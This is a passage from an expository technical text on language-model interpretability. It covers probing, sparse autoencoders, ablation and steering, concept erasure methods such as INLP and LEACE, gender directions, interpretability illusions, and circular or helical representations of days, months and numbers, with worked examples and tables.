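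So $a_2$ stands for the pear in one text and amaranth in another, but its function is the same in both. Zhou calls such a vector "a place in the context, not a meaning". Similarly, a direction for what the current speaker believes would have a fixed function, but its contents would change with the conversation.

The shared positions exist only at certain depths. In Gemma, adding the difference selected the intended fact in 44% of cases at block 22 and in none at block 23. In later blocks, the vector increasingly held the answer itself. When the facts were given in short paragraphs, with varied verbs and unrelated sentences between them, the success rate fell to 45% in Qwen, 42% in Gemma and 14% in Llama, so the account holds most clearly for tidy lists.

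### What sparse autoencoders assume about a text

Sparse autoencoders use one list of directions for every position in every text. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that their training also builds in false assumptions about how a text unfolds. For a text of $T$ tokens, training minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i x_{i,t} \Big)$$

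where $\hat{h}_t$ is the rebuilt vector at position $t$, $x_{i,t}$ is the strength of direction $i$ there, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on strength. Minimising a sum like this is equivalent to finding the most probable strengths under a prior, a set of expectations held before seeing the data. The prior here is proportional to

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_i x_{i,t}\Big)$$

It is a product with the same factor for every token, so it models the concepts at each position as independent of those at every other position, with about the same number expected at the end of a text as at the start.

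In two language models, Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions over which token vectors vary grows steadily with position in the text. The preceding 500 token vectors could also account for up to 80% of the variance of the next one, whereas 500 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would account for only 12% on average.

They prove that the autoencoder must describe some neighbouring vectors with different sets of directions if the vectors vary locally in at least as many dimensions as the number of directions it may use at once. This breaks a smooth shape, such as a circle of weekdays, into pieces. Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, first predicts as much of each vector as it can from the earlier ones, then applies the sparse code only to the remainder. The predictable part tracked slow changes, such as the events in a story or the turns between user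 and assistant. It also reflected the correct parse of garden-path sentences, which ordinary sparse autoencoders had trouble with.

Assuming that a direction's activations are independent across tokens is different from assuming that its meaning is fixed. A direction for Harry Potter could stay active through a whole chapter, which violates independence, and still mean Harry Potter at every token. The prior only penalizes this pattern, and good evidence can outweigh the penalty. The limit on how many directions can be active at once is a more serious problem for long texts.

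Lampinen and colleagues agree with Lubana and colleagues that interpretability methods need to account for change over a text. They also raise a stronger objection, that a direction's meaning may itself change within one conversation. Their evidence for this comes from probes and steering. They did not run a sparse autoencoder on the chakras conversation, so it is unknown whether the autoencoder's directions would reverse as the probe did, or whether separate directions would represent the role.

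## Whether the model uses the direction

A probe can read a concept perfectly from a vector even if the rest of the model ignores that concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

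The output is always $x$. A probe on $h_1$ recovers $x$ without error, but $h_1$ has a weight of zero in the output, so changing $h_1$ doesn't change the output. Similarly, a language model's vector at *Maria* could encode her gender at some layer even if no later computation uses it.

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from vectors, reports that linear probes identify a word's part of speech best in BERT's earlier layers. But erasing that information had only a mild effect on BERT's predictions up to layer 8, and the largest effect at layer 11 of 12. Later layers may work out the part of speech again from whatever remains in the vectors, so the mild effect doesn't prove that BERT ignores the information in early layers.

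### Removing, setting and adding

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the token vector while the model runs and see how the output changes. In the earlier example, $h = (2, 1)$ and $g = (0.6, 0.8)$, so the projection is 2.0.

Ablation removes the component along $g$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot g)\,g = (0.8, -0.6)$$

The projection is now 0. Researchers can also set the projection to any value $c$:

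$$h' = h + (c - h \cdot g)\,g$$

With $c = -2$, this adds $-4g = (-2.4, -3.2)$ and gives $(-0.4, -2.2)$. If $c$ is the projection measured in another text, the operation replaces one component of the vector with its value from that text. For example, one could run the model on "My sister is a nurse" but give *nurse* the projection it has in "My brother is a nurse".

Steering adds the same multiple of $g$ whatever the vector was before:

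$$h' = h + \alpha g$$

With $\alpha = 3$, the result is $(3.8, 3.4)$ and the projection rises to 5. Steering keeps the differences between vectors along $g$, whereas ablation erases them. Ablation therefore tests whether the output depends on those differences, and steering tests whether adding more of the direction can produce the concept.

A projection of zero isn't necessarily neutral. Suppose women's names project to 5 on average and men's names to 3, because all token vectors share a component along $g$. Ablation moves both to 0, which is further from the feminine average than any ordinary masculine name is. Setting the projection to 4, the midpoint, would remove the distinction while keeping the projections in their usual range.

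### What the controls have to rule out

Any large change to a vector may disturb the model, so researchers need to compare the effect of ablating the gender direction with that of an equally large change in a random direction. Ablating a random direction can change the vector much less. For example, a token vector of length 50 in 4,096 dimensions has a typical projection of about 0.8 on a random direction. If its projection on the gender direction is 5, ablating the gender direction changes the vector about six times as much as ablating a random one. The control should therefore move the vector by 5 in a random direction.

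Researchers also need to measure outputs that shouldn't change. Adding a sentiment direction to the vectors of a film review should make the model's continuation more favourable without changing the film's title or introducing grammatical errors. If a truth direction only makes the model output *Yes* more often, researchers can detect this by testing it on equal numbers of questions whose correct answers are *Yes* and *No*.

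Finally, the experiment should test changes at several layers, because later layers may undo an early change, and a late change may come after the model has used the information.

### A female direction in models that read images

In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) used both ablation and steering to study gender in vision-language models. These models cut an image into patches and give each patch a token vector, which passes through the same layers as the text. The study used images of faceless or obscured people at work. When asked to guess male or female, four models answered male for 88 to 97% of the images of hairdressers.

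In the middle layers, however, the vectors for several of these occupations were closer to words for women than to words for men. This leaning faded or reversed before the output. To find out whether it affected the answer at all, Marin-Llobet and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of male words from that of female words in Qwen2-VL-7B. They then ablated the resulting direction from every image token at layer 16, leaving the text tokens alone. The share of images that the model called female changed as follows:

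| Occupation | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 65% | 30% |
| Preschool teacher | 60% | 40% |
| Librarian | 50% | 40% |
| Pilot | 45% | 30% |
| Firefighter | 0% | 0% |

There were only 20 images per occupation, so the change for librarians is two images. The result for firefighters can't show that the ablation doesn't affect male occupations, since the rate was already 0% and couldn't fall. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also don't report a control that ablates a random direction. The drop for nurses is large enough to suggest that the model uses the direction, but this experiment alone doesn't rule out that the ablation damaged the model more generally and made it default to *male*.

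The steering experiment is more convincing. Marin-Llobet and colleagues computed the direction from images, subtracting the average vector for visibly male people from the average for visibly female people. They added it to the image tokens of 30 images for each of three occupations that the model usually labeled male. In Qwen2-VL, the share of *female* answers rose from about 22% to 100% as the strength increased. In another model, LLaVA, it reached about 97% before larger additions began to degrade the text. A random vector of the same length changed the rate by only a few percentage points at every layer and strength.

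Adding the direction in the late layers did not change the answer. Marin-Llobet and colleagues caution that vectors in those layers are several times longer, so the same addition is a smaller relative change. The ablation direction came from words and the steering direction came from images, and nobody has shown that they are the same. The experiments also measured only one forced choice, so they do not show whether steering changed other things the model would have said about the person.

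### Neurons that write gender

Researchers can also intervene on the neurons that write to a direction. In Llama-7B, Yu and Ananiadou found a neuron in layer 11 whose output raises the scores of *herself* and *woman* and lowers those of *himself* and *male*. Its activation was 0.15 for "The nurse is a" and $-0.04$ for "The guard is a". Setting such a neuron's activation to zero removes what it adds along its writing vector, but leaves anything that the embedding or other neurons contribute along the same direction.

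Choosing which neurons to edit was difficult. Two neurons in layer 2 ranked among the ten most important for gender bias across 1,000 cases, but they respond to the start token and support many other abilities. When Yu and Ananiadou set just these two to zero, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 31.5% on reading comprehension and from 51.9% to 7.5% on arithmetic.

They therefore excluded neurons that act at the start token, tested the remaining candidates for side effects, and edited 50. The table compares this edit with two alternatives in Llama-7B. The stereotype score, which is also higher for sensible text, is best at 100, and the gender gap is best at zero.

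| Method | Stereotype score | Gender gap | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.5 | 0.95 | 63.5% | 51.9% |
| The 50 selected neurons | 61.6 | 0.81 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| 50 neurons chosen by an earlier method | 70.4 | 0.73 | 28.5% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on reversed stereotypes | 65.3 | 0.63 | 55.5% | 54.2% |

The earlier selection method scores better on gender than the careful one, but it ruins the model. The damage was even clearer in Vicuna-7B, a chatbot based on Llama. Editing the neurons with the largest activations cut its gender gap from 1.16 to 0.13, but its accuracy on school science questions fell from 73.2% to 22.8%. The gap may have shrunk because the damaged model could no longer distinguish *woman* from *man*, just as it could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

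Changing the 50 selected neurons reduces the gender gap by only about 15%, but it does so without measurable harm, which is evidence that the model uses them for gender. The remaining 85% may come from many other neurons, from attention, or from the embeddings.

### Changing the presumed gender of the user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a chatbot interface that uses the probes Yida Chen and colleagues trained to read a user's attributes. A panel beside the conversation shows the model's apparent estimate of the user's age, gender and education, which starts as "unknown". In the user study, one version only displayed these readings, while another let people change them, so a user could switch the presumed gender and compare the replies.

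As the conversations went on, the readings became steadily more accurate for men but improved little for women, whose gender and education the probes often misclassified. If correcting a wrong reading changes the answer, the direction used for the correction can affect the answer, but the model may not have relied on the wrong reading before it was corrected.

Free-text replies are also harder to score than a choice between *male* and *female*. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of how models report their own internal states, gave pairs of replies in random order to a separate language model, which had to pick the reply steered towards the intended end of a probe's direction. Two unsteered replies served as a control, with an expected accuracy of 50%. The judge's accuracy increased with steering strength for 30 of 32 combinations of model and concept. The same design could measure whether changing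 a user's presumed gender makes replies more stereotyped, and a second judge could check whether the advice itself got worse.

### Erasing a concept by repeated projection

Ablating one direction may leave the same concept readable along others, as Gonen and Goldberg found in debiased word vectors. To address this, iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier for the concept, removes the direction of the classifier's weights from every vector, and repeats both steps on the resulting vectors until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

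The toy model of *man* $(-1, 0)$, *woman* $(1, 0)$, *king* $(0.2, 1.6)$ and *queen* $(2.2, 1.6)$ shows how this can go wrong. The probe $w = (1, -0.75)$ separates the genders perfectly. After INLP removes that direction, the words differ only along the perpendicular direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, where *man* is at $-0.6$, *woman* at 0.6, *king* at 1.4 and *queen* at 2.6. The feminine words still average 1.6 and the masculine words 0.4, so a second classifier can still get three of the four right. Removing its direction as well moves all four words to the origin, which erases the difference between *king* and *man* along with gender.

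This also happens in real models. *LEACE* describes 20 rounds of INLP on 18 parts of speech in BERT, which removed 360 of the 768 dimensions. Even then, a classifier could do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. When an intervention like this makes the model's predictions worse, it is hard to know whether the cause is the loss of the concept or the loss of other information removed with it.

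### LEACE, and what it guarantees

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) calculates the edit in one step. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the means of two classes, $\mu$ the mean of all the vectors and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. For two classes, and when $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the general formula reduces to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot \delta}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

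LEACE thus measures the concept with a probe $w$ and subtracts it along the difference of means $\delta$. In the toy model, $\delta = (2, 0)$ and $w = (2, -1.5)$, which has the same direction as the earlier probe. *Man* and *woman* both become $(0, 0)$, and *king* and *queen* both become $(1.2, 1.6)$, which is the royalty component. Ordinary ablation along $\delta$ would turn *king* and *queen* into $(0, 1.6)$, removing part of their royalty component too.

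If the vectors have a mean of zero and vary equally and independently in all directions, $w$ equals $\delta$ and the formula becomes ordinary ablation. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that, under those conditions, ablation is the smallest edit of this type that removes all correlation with the concept. Token vectors in language models meet neither condition.

The guarantee follows from the class means. After LEACE, both classes have the same mean vector. Take a linear classifier that gives $h$ the score $b + u \cdot h$, and a convex loss function $L$, such as the one that logistic regression minimises. Convexity means that the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the average score. If $\mu_z$ is the mean of class $z$,

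$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(b + u \cdot h,\, z)\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(b + u \cdot \mu_z,\, z)\big]$$

When the class means are equal, the right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that gives every vector the same score, so no linear classifier can achieve a lower convex loss than the best constant guess. Only equal means guarantee this. Among edits that make the means equal by multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant, LEACE changes the vectors least in mean squared distance.

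The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. Suppose that, along some direction after erasure, four women all score 0 and four men score 1, 1, 1 and $-3$. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression learns nothing from the scores. But a rule that labels every score above 0.5 male and the rest female classifies seven of the eight people correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equal means also don't prevent a linear score from ranking one group above the other. Here, a randomly chosen man scores higher than a randomly chosen woman 75% of the time.

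The mean scores for women and men can also be equal over a whole dataset but differ within parts of it. If female nurses score 1 and male nurses $-1$, while female surgeons score $-1$ and male surgeons 1, women and men have the same overall mean, but gender is easy to read from the score once the occupation is known.

A similar problem may explain the results on the Bias in Bios biographies. After LEACE removed gender from BERT's final vectors, the accuracy of a classifier predicting occupations fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. A measure of the gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their occupation fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the edited vectors raised it to 0.158. LEACE's guarantee doesn't limit this gap because the gap compares women and men within each occupation.

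### Nonlinear recovery and later layers

A nonlinear classifier may still recover the concept. If half the women have a value of $-1$ along some direction, the other half have 1, and all the men have 0, the means are equal but the absolute value separates the groups. A transformer can compute this absolute value by adding the outputs of two feed-forward neurons, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$. If both neurons write along the same vector, a linear classifier can recover gender again one layer later.

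Later layers can also restore the concept from other words in the text. Erasing gender from the vector at *nurse* doesn't affect the vector at *sister* earlier in the sentence, and a later attention head can copy gender from there back to *nurse*. The LEACE paper therefore proposes concept scrubbing, which edits the vectors at every layer. The method fits an eraser for one layer and runs the edited vectors through that layer before fitting the next eraser, because each edit changes the vectors in later layers.

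They tested this on parts of speech in Llama 7B, measuring prediction error in bits per byte of text. Scrubbing raised the error from 0.69 to 1.73. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions had no visible effect. That control is rather weak, because fewer than 20 random dimensions out of 4,096 hold less than 0.5% of a vector's squared length on average.

An older method that also makes the class means equal, but ignores correlations between features, raised the error to 3.24. Predicting tokens from their frequency alone gives a lower error, 2.90. Both methods remove the same linear information, so most of the older method's damage must come from its other effects. Anyone who used only the older method would greatly overestimate how much the model depends on parts of speech.

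### Why steering fails on some inputs

Steering can work on average and still fail, or have the opposite effect, on particular inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for geometric measures that predict these failures. He tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each steering vector was the average difference between token vectors for answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't.

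Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. If one pair of answers differs by $(1, 2)$ and another by $(1, -2)$, the steering vector is their average, $(1, 0)$. Its cosine with each difference is only 0.45, and its second component, where each pair differs most, is zero.

Steering was also more reliable when the two classes were well separated along the steering direction. Suppose each class has a bell-shaped distribution, and we move the negative examples by the full distance between the class means. About 2% of the moved examples stay on the negative side of the midpoint between the original means if those means are four standard deviations apart, compared with about 31% if they are one standard deviation apart.

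Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly. The evidence is correlational, so the differences could also point different ways because the question set mixes several behaviours, each of which a single direction approximates well.

Adding even a good direction can affect some inputs more than others, because later layers are nonlinear. For the earlier neuron, which computes $\max(0, \text{gender} + \text{medicine} - 4)$, adding 1 to gender leaves the output at zero at $(0, 3)$ but raises it from 0.4 to 1.4 at $(1.4, 3)$. The effect can also depend on what came earlier in a conversation, as when Lampinen and colleagues found that steering towards *Yes* produced *No*.

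Braun also compared seven ways of phrasing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a vector is the direction the model uses, because any vector with a large enough component along that direction may also work.

### An effect through an unused pathway

The small network from the start of this section shows how swapping a component can succeed for the wrong reason. Its hidden values are $(1, 0, 1)$ when the input is 1 and $(5, 0, 5)$ when the input is 5. Replacing the third coordinate in the first run with its value from the second gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as it should.

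Swapping along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ instead adds $(2, 2, 0)$, because the two projections on $v$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $5/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden values become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The swap works perfectly, although in normal operation the first coordinate has no effect on the output and the second is always zero. It works because the inputs differ in the first coordinate, and moving along $v$ carries that difference into the second, which the network doesn't otherwise use but which does affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Ablation has the same weakness, since removing $v$ from $(x, 0, x)$ leaves $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, for which the output is always 0.

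Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with *Mary*. Earlier work had shown that the model relies on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the feed-forward part of layer 8 contributes little to this. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched that part's 3,072 neurons for a direction that would make the model output the other name, and did the same in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much each swap reduced the correct name's lead. A value above 100% means that the wrong name leads on average.

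| What they swapped | Feed-forward neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without the part later computation ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | $-8$% | 123.6% |

The neurons write into only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their space have no effect on the output. Most of the effect in the feed-forward part depended on these dimensions, and swapping all the neurons slightly favored the correct name. Makelov and colleagues could also find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, the effect hardly depended on the corresponding space, which is the part that has no effect on the three attention heads that mainly do this task.

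In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test also rejects genuine directions. In the small network, they take the third coordinate, which does carry the input, and remove the part that doesn't affect the output. Swapping along the remaining direction, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, gives 1.8 instead of 5.

That calculation uses a remaining vector shorter than length one, but the swapping formula requires a direction of length one. After rescaling, the swap gives $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make their objection stronger, but here it removes the discrepancy. The test is still unreliable in this network, because the misleading direction $v$ passes in the same way. The network has only one output, so the part of any direction that affects the output lies on the same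 line.

Their more general argument, which doesn't depend on the example, is that a genuine direction will usually have some component that has no effect on the model's next step. Text makes a model's vectors vary along many directions at once, and nothing in training forces this variation to avoid dimensions that don't affect the next step. Finding such a component is therefore not enough to call the direction an illusion. Makelov and colleagues themselves accept that the labels in their small network are somewhat arbitrary, because rotating the hidden coordinates can swap the genuine and the misleading direction.

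Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The swaps in feed-forward layers changed at most 4.2% of the model's answers, although the model performs the task correctly 91.6% of the time, so they think the search found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the work, so a swap in one of them that removes nearly half of the correct name's lead matters even if the answer rarely changes. The swap of the whole layer favours their reading, because it did not move the answer towards the wrong name, as would be expected if the layer normally passed on the position of the names. Makelov and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that the layer instead contains two signals that cancel.

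The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most within a component that other information can bypass. The risk is lower for a gender direction computed from differences of means in the residual stream, because researchers don't choose it for its effect on the output and every contribution at a given position passes through the same vector.

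## Concepts that a single direction does not capture

Gender suits a single direction because the word pairs that define it consist of opposites. The seven days of the week form a cycle, so they are a harder test of the strong claim that a network represents every concept it uses as a direction.

### Why a week doesn't fit on a line

The days of the week cannot have distinct positions on a line if moving to the next day always adds the same step $s$. Seven steps lead from Monday back to Monday, so $7s = 0$ and the step must be zero. A line could hold the days in order, from Monday at 0 to Sunday at 6. But Sunday would then be as far as possible from Monday, and moving to the next day would add 1 on six days and subtract 6 on Sunday.

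A plane removes the problem. Number the days from Monday as 0 and put day $k$ at the point

$$\left(\cos \frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin \frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

Moving forward one day is now a turn of about 51.4 degrees. Saturday is day 5, at 257.1 degrees, and two more days add 102.9 degrees to make 360, which is Monday again. For a fixed number of days, the turn is a matrix multiplication and therefore linear. If the number of days varies, the model has to add two angles, and the formula $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$ multiplies coordinates by each other, which no linear function can do.

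Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent days of the week and months of the year as circles. They grouped sparse autoencoder directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt token vectors from one group at a time, and looked for shapes that don't split into simpler features. Latitude and longitude might split into two features, if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. On a unit circle, the second coordinate must be 0 when the first is 1, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence.

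They then used 49 prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", to test whether models use the circle. Llama 3 8B answered 29 correctly and Mistral answered 31. GPT-2 also has a circle but answered only 8 correctly, about as many as guessing would give.

Engels and colleagues took the vector at the day's token, replaced its point on the circle with another day's point, and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts, so that only the position in the plane still indicated the day. In the early layers, this moved the scores towards the new day's answer almost as far as replacing the whole vector did. They also tried points across the plane in layer 5 of Mistral and found that the answer depended on the angle.

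### A circle the model doesn't turn

The intervention shows that later layers read the day from the circle, but not that they rotate it to get the answer. At least one model gets the answer without rotation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, computes $6 + 8 = 14$, and then converts 14 to February.

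The evidence comes from swapping parts of vectors between tasks at layer 18, where the sum first appears. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part from the August question into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. Across all such swaps, it output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases and never output a month. Swaps from addition into the month questions also worked. At the final position, where the model computes the sum, a circle of months didn't become readable until layers 22 to 25.

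Feucht and colleagues found the parts they swapped by optimisation, which carries the risk that Makelov and colleagues described. But they ran the search on each task separately, so it could not have found something that only worked across tasks.

If the model doesn't rotate the circle, something else must explain why the circle exists. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) traces it to how often words occur together. For two months, this depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The principal components of a co-occurrence table with this property are sine and cosine waves, and if neighbouring months co-occur most, the slowest pair of waves dominates. Plotting the months on that pair gives a circle. The circle remained when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence containing two months, presumably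 because words like *snow* still indicate the season. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) also reports cyclical arrangements arising from correlated words, in a small model built to study superposition.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

If the days of the week lie on a circle, a point between Monday and Tuesday might mean Monday night. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" did. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt this interpretation. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty".

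They also steered the day's vector halfway towards the next or previous day in prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction perpendicular to the plane of the circle moved the prediction by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day, but not as a position between days on the circle.

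The vectors also don't settle between days when the day is uncertain. When a prompt changed from "always on Monday, never on Tuesday" towards an even split, the vectors stayed near one of the two days and moved 21 to 27% closer to the centre. Gupta and colleagues therefore describe seven spokes instead of a ring. When they moved the vector around the circle at an early layer, later layers responded little near each day and changed quickly between days, which supports this description. Part of that pattern comes from the scores of the seven day names, which are separate tokens, but some of it remained when they excluded those scores.

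The test by Gupta and colleagues that is most relevant to context used 16-token excerpts of web text, each ending in a day of the week. Vectors for the same day were widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius. When they replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven vectors, the spread fell to 0.23 times the radius. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven vectors together, without rotating the circle. This shift corresponds to a change in the offset $o_C$ in the earlier equation for a projection.

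### Numbers on a spiral

Numbers have an order that never returns to its start, but their last digits repeat. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both properties in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They model the vector for a number $a$ as a linear map applied to nine values: $a$ itself, and the pair

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}$$

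for each of the periods $T = 2, 5, 10$ and $100$. A line combined with one circle makes a spiral, or helix, and this is a helix with four circles. The numbers 27 and 37 share a point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, but lie 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 100 and at different places on the line.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use this shape by running a problem with the wrong first number and replacing that number's vector with the helix's approximation of the right number's vector. The table compares how much this raised the right answer's score with the effect of inserting the right number's actual vector, that vector's first nine principal components, or a polynomial with the same number of terms.

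| Task | Actual vector | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix captures most of the information that matters for addition and subtraction. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order does not, so it is unlikely that nine terms are flexible enough to fit any data. The principal components do better than the helix on the other three tasks, so the vectors must contain useful information that the helix leaves out.

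For whole numbers, the circle with period 2 collapses to two points, $+1$ for even and $-1$ for odd, so one projection separates them. The circle with period 10 already determines whether a number is even, because it gives the last digit, but even and odd numbers alternate around it, so no straight line separates them.

### Why representations curve

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives a general reason for curved representations, which is that they let a linear readout express more functions of a concept. Suppose a model stores a year as a position $z$ between 0 and 1 on a straight line. A linear readout can only rise or fall steadily with $z$, so it cannot peak at a decade in the middle of the range, such as the 1950s. If the model stores $(z, z^2)$ instead, the points lie on a curve, and the linear readout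 $z - z^2$ peaks at $z = 0.5$. Bending the curve into further dimensions makes more functions of the year available to a single projection.

In this account, a concept is a set of possible values with a distance between them, such as years on a timeline or hues on a colour wheel. Modell and colleagues assume that each value $z$ has its own vector of length one, and that for nearby values the cosine falls with the squared distance $d^2$, as approximately $1 - c\,d^2$ for some constant $c$. The squared distance between two unit vectors is two minus twice their cosine, so

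$$\lVert v(z) - v(z') \rVert^2 \approx 2 - 2(1 - c\,d^2) = 2c\,d^2$$

Small changes in the concept's value correspond to proportional distances between vectors, and adding up these distances gives the distance along the curve. The straight-line distance between vectors for values that are far apart can be misleading, because the curve may bend back towards itself.

Modell and colleagues tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. The years lay along a curve in almost perfect order. Distances along the curve closely matched differences in $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, with a correlation of 0.99, but did not match the number of years between points. On the logarithmic scale, the nine years from 1990 to 1999 take up almost five times as much of the curve as those from 1900 to 1909. Modell and colleagues chose this formula after plain differences in years had failed to fit,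 and used 2019 because OpenAI released GPT-2 that year. Testing a model with a different release date would show whether the date matters.

A curve also changes how to interpret the output of a sparse autoencoder. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), an autoencoder can capture a curve with a compact group of directions that together span it, or with many directions that each cover a small piece. In the second case, dozens of features that seem to represent separate years may belong to one concept.

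### Animals, mammals and made-up categories

Categories such as mammal, bird and fish have no natural order. If all three are equally different, their vectors should form an equilateral triangle, which doesn't fit on a line. In general, $k$ equally distant points need $k - 1$ dimensions.

The follow-up by Park, Choe and colleagues represents such categories as the corners of a many-sided shape, and adds a prediction about hierarchies. If $v_{\text{animal}}$ and $v_{\text{mammal}}$ are the vectors for the two concepts, then

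$$(v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}) \cdot v_{\text{animal}} = 0$$

The difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" should be perpendicular to the vector for "animal". Steering a representation from one kind of animal to another would then leave its "is an animal" component unchanged.

The cosine between these two vectors was close to zero, but Lee and colleagues explain why the comparison with random vectors lends this result little weight. Two random vectors $m$ and $r$ of equal length are nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, so the cosine between $m - r$ and $r$ is about $-0.71$. A random control will always fail the test because subtracting $r$ gives the difference a component opposite to $r$.

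Set membership alone can also produce the predicted zero. Take $n$ perpendicular vectors of length one, and let $a$ be the average of all of them and $b$ the average of any $m$ of them. Then

$$b \cdot a = \frac{m}{mn} = \frac{1}{n} = a \cdot a$$

so $b - a$ is exactly perpendicular to $a$, whatever the words mean. Park and colleagues' estimator is more elaborate than an average, but this helps explain why Golechha and colleagues saw the same pattern for a category containing *toaster* and *penguin*. Testing on words that did not help estimate the category vector avoids the problem. For perpendicular vectors, a left-out word has a dot product of zero with the average of the others, whereas a real animal direction should also pick out new animals.

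Overlap between directions is better evidence than perpendicularity, since chance produces little overlap. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 directions from opposites such as *beautiful* and *ugly* or *soft* and *hard*. Three principal components explained over 45% of the variance among these directions in Llama 3.2 3B and over 33% in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with the 9% expected if the directions were perpendicular. When they steered a word along one direction, the model's ratings of it on the others also changed, roughly in proportion to the cosines between the directions. For instance, steering *piano* toward *beautiful* should also make the model rate it as *softer*. Even a concept with two clear ends may therefore be hard to change on its own.

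### Concepts as regions

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* keeps linear directions but uses many of them for one concept. Each attribute $m$, such as "has feathers", has a direction $d_m$ and a threshold $\tau_m$, and an object with vector $v$ has the attribute if

$$v \cdot d_m \geq \tau_m$$

This condition selects everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where several conditions hold at once. For example, if birds are things that fly, have feathers and lay eggs, and eagles are birds that also hunt, then the region for eagles lies inside the region for birds. One can combine two concepts by requiring the attributes of both, or by finding the smallest concept that covers both. A lattice is an ordering in which both operations always have a result.

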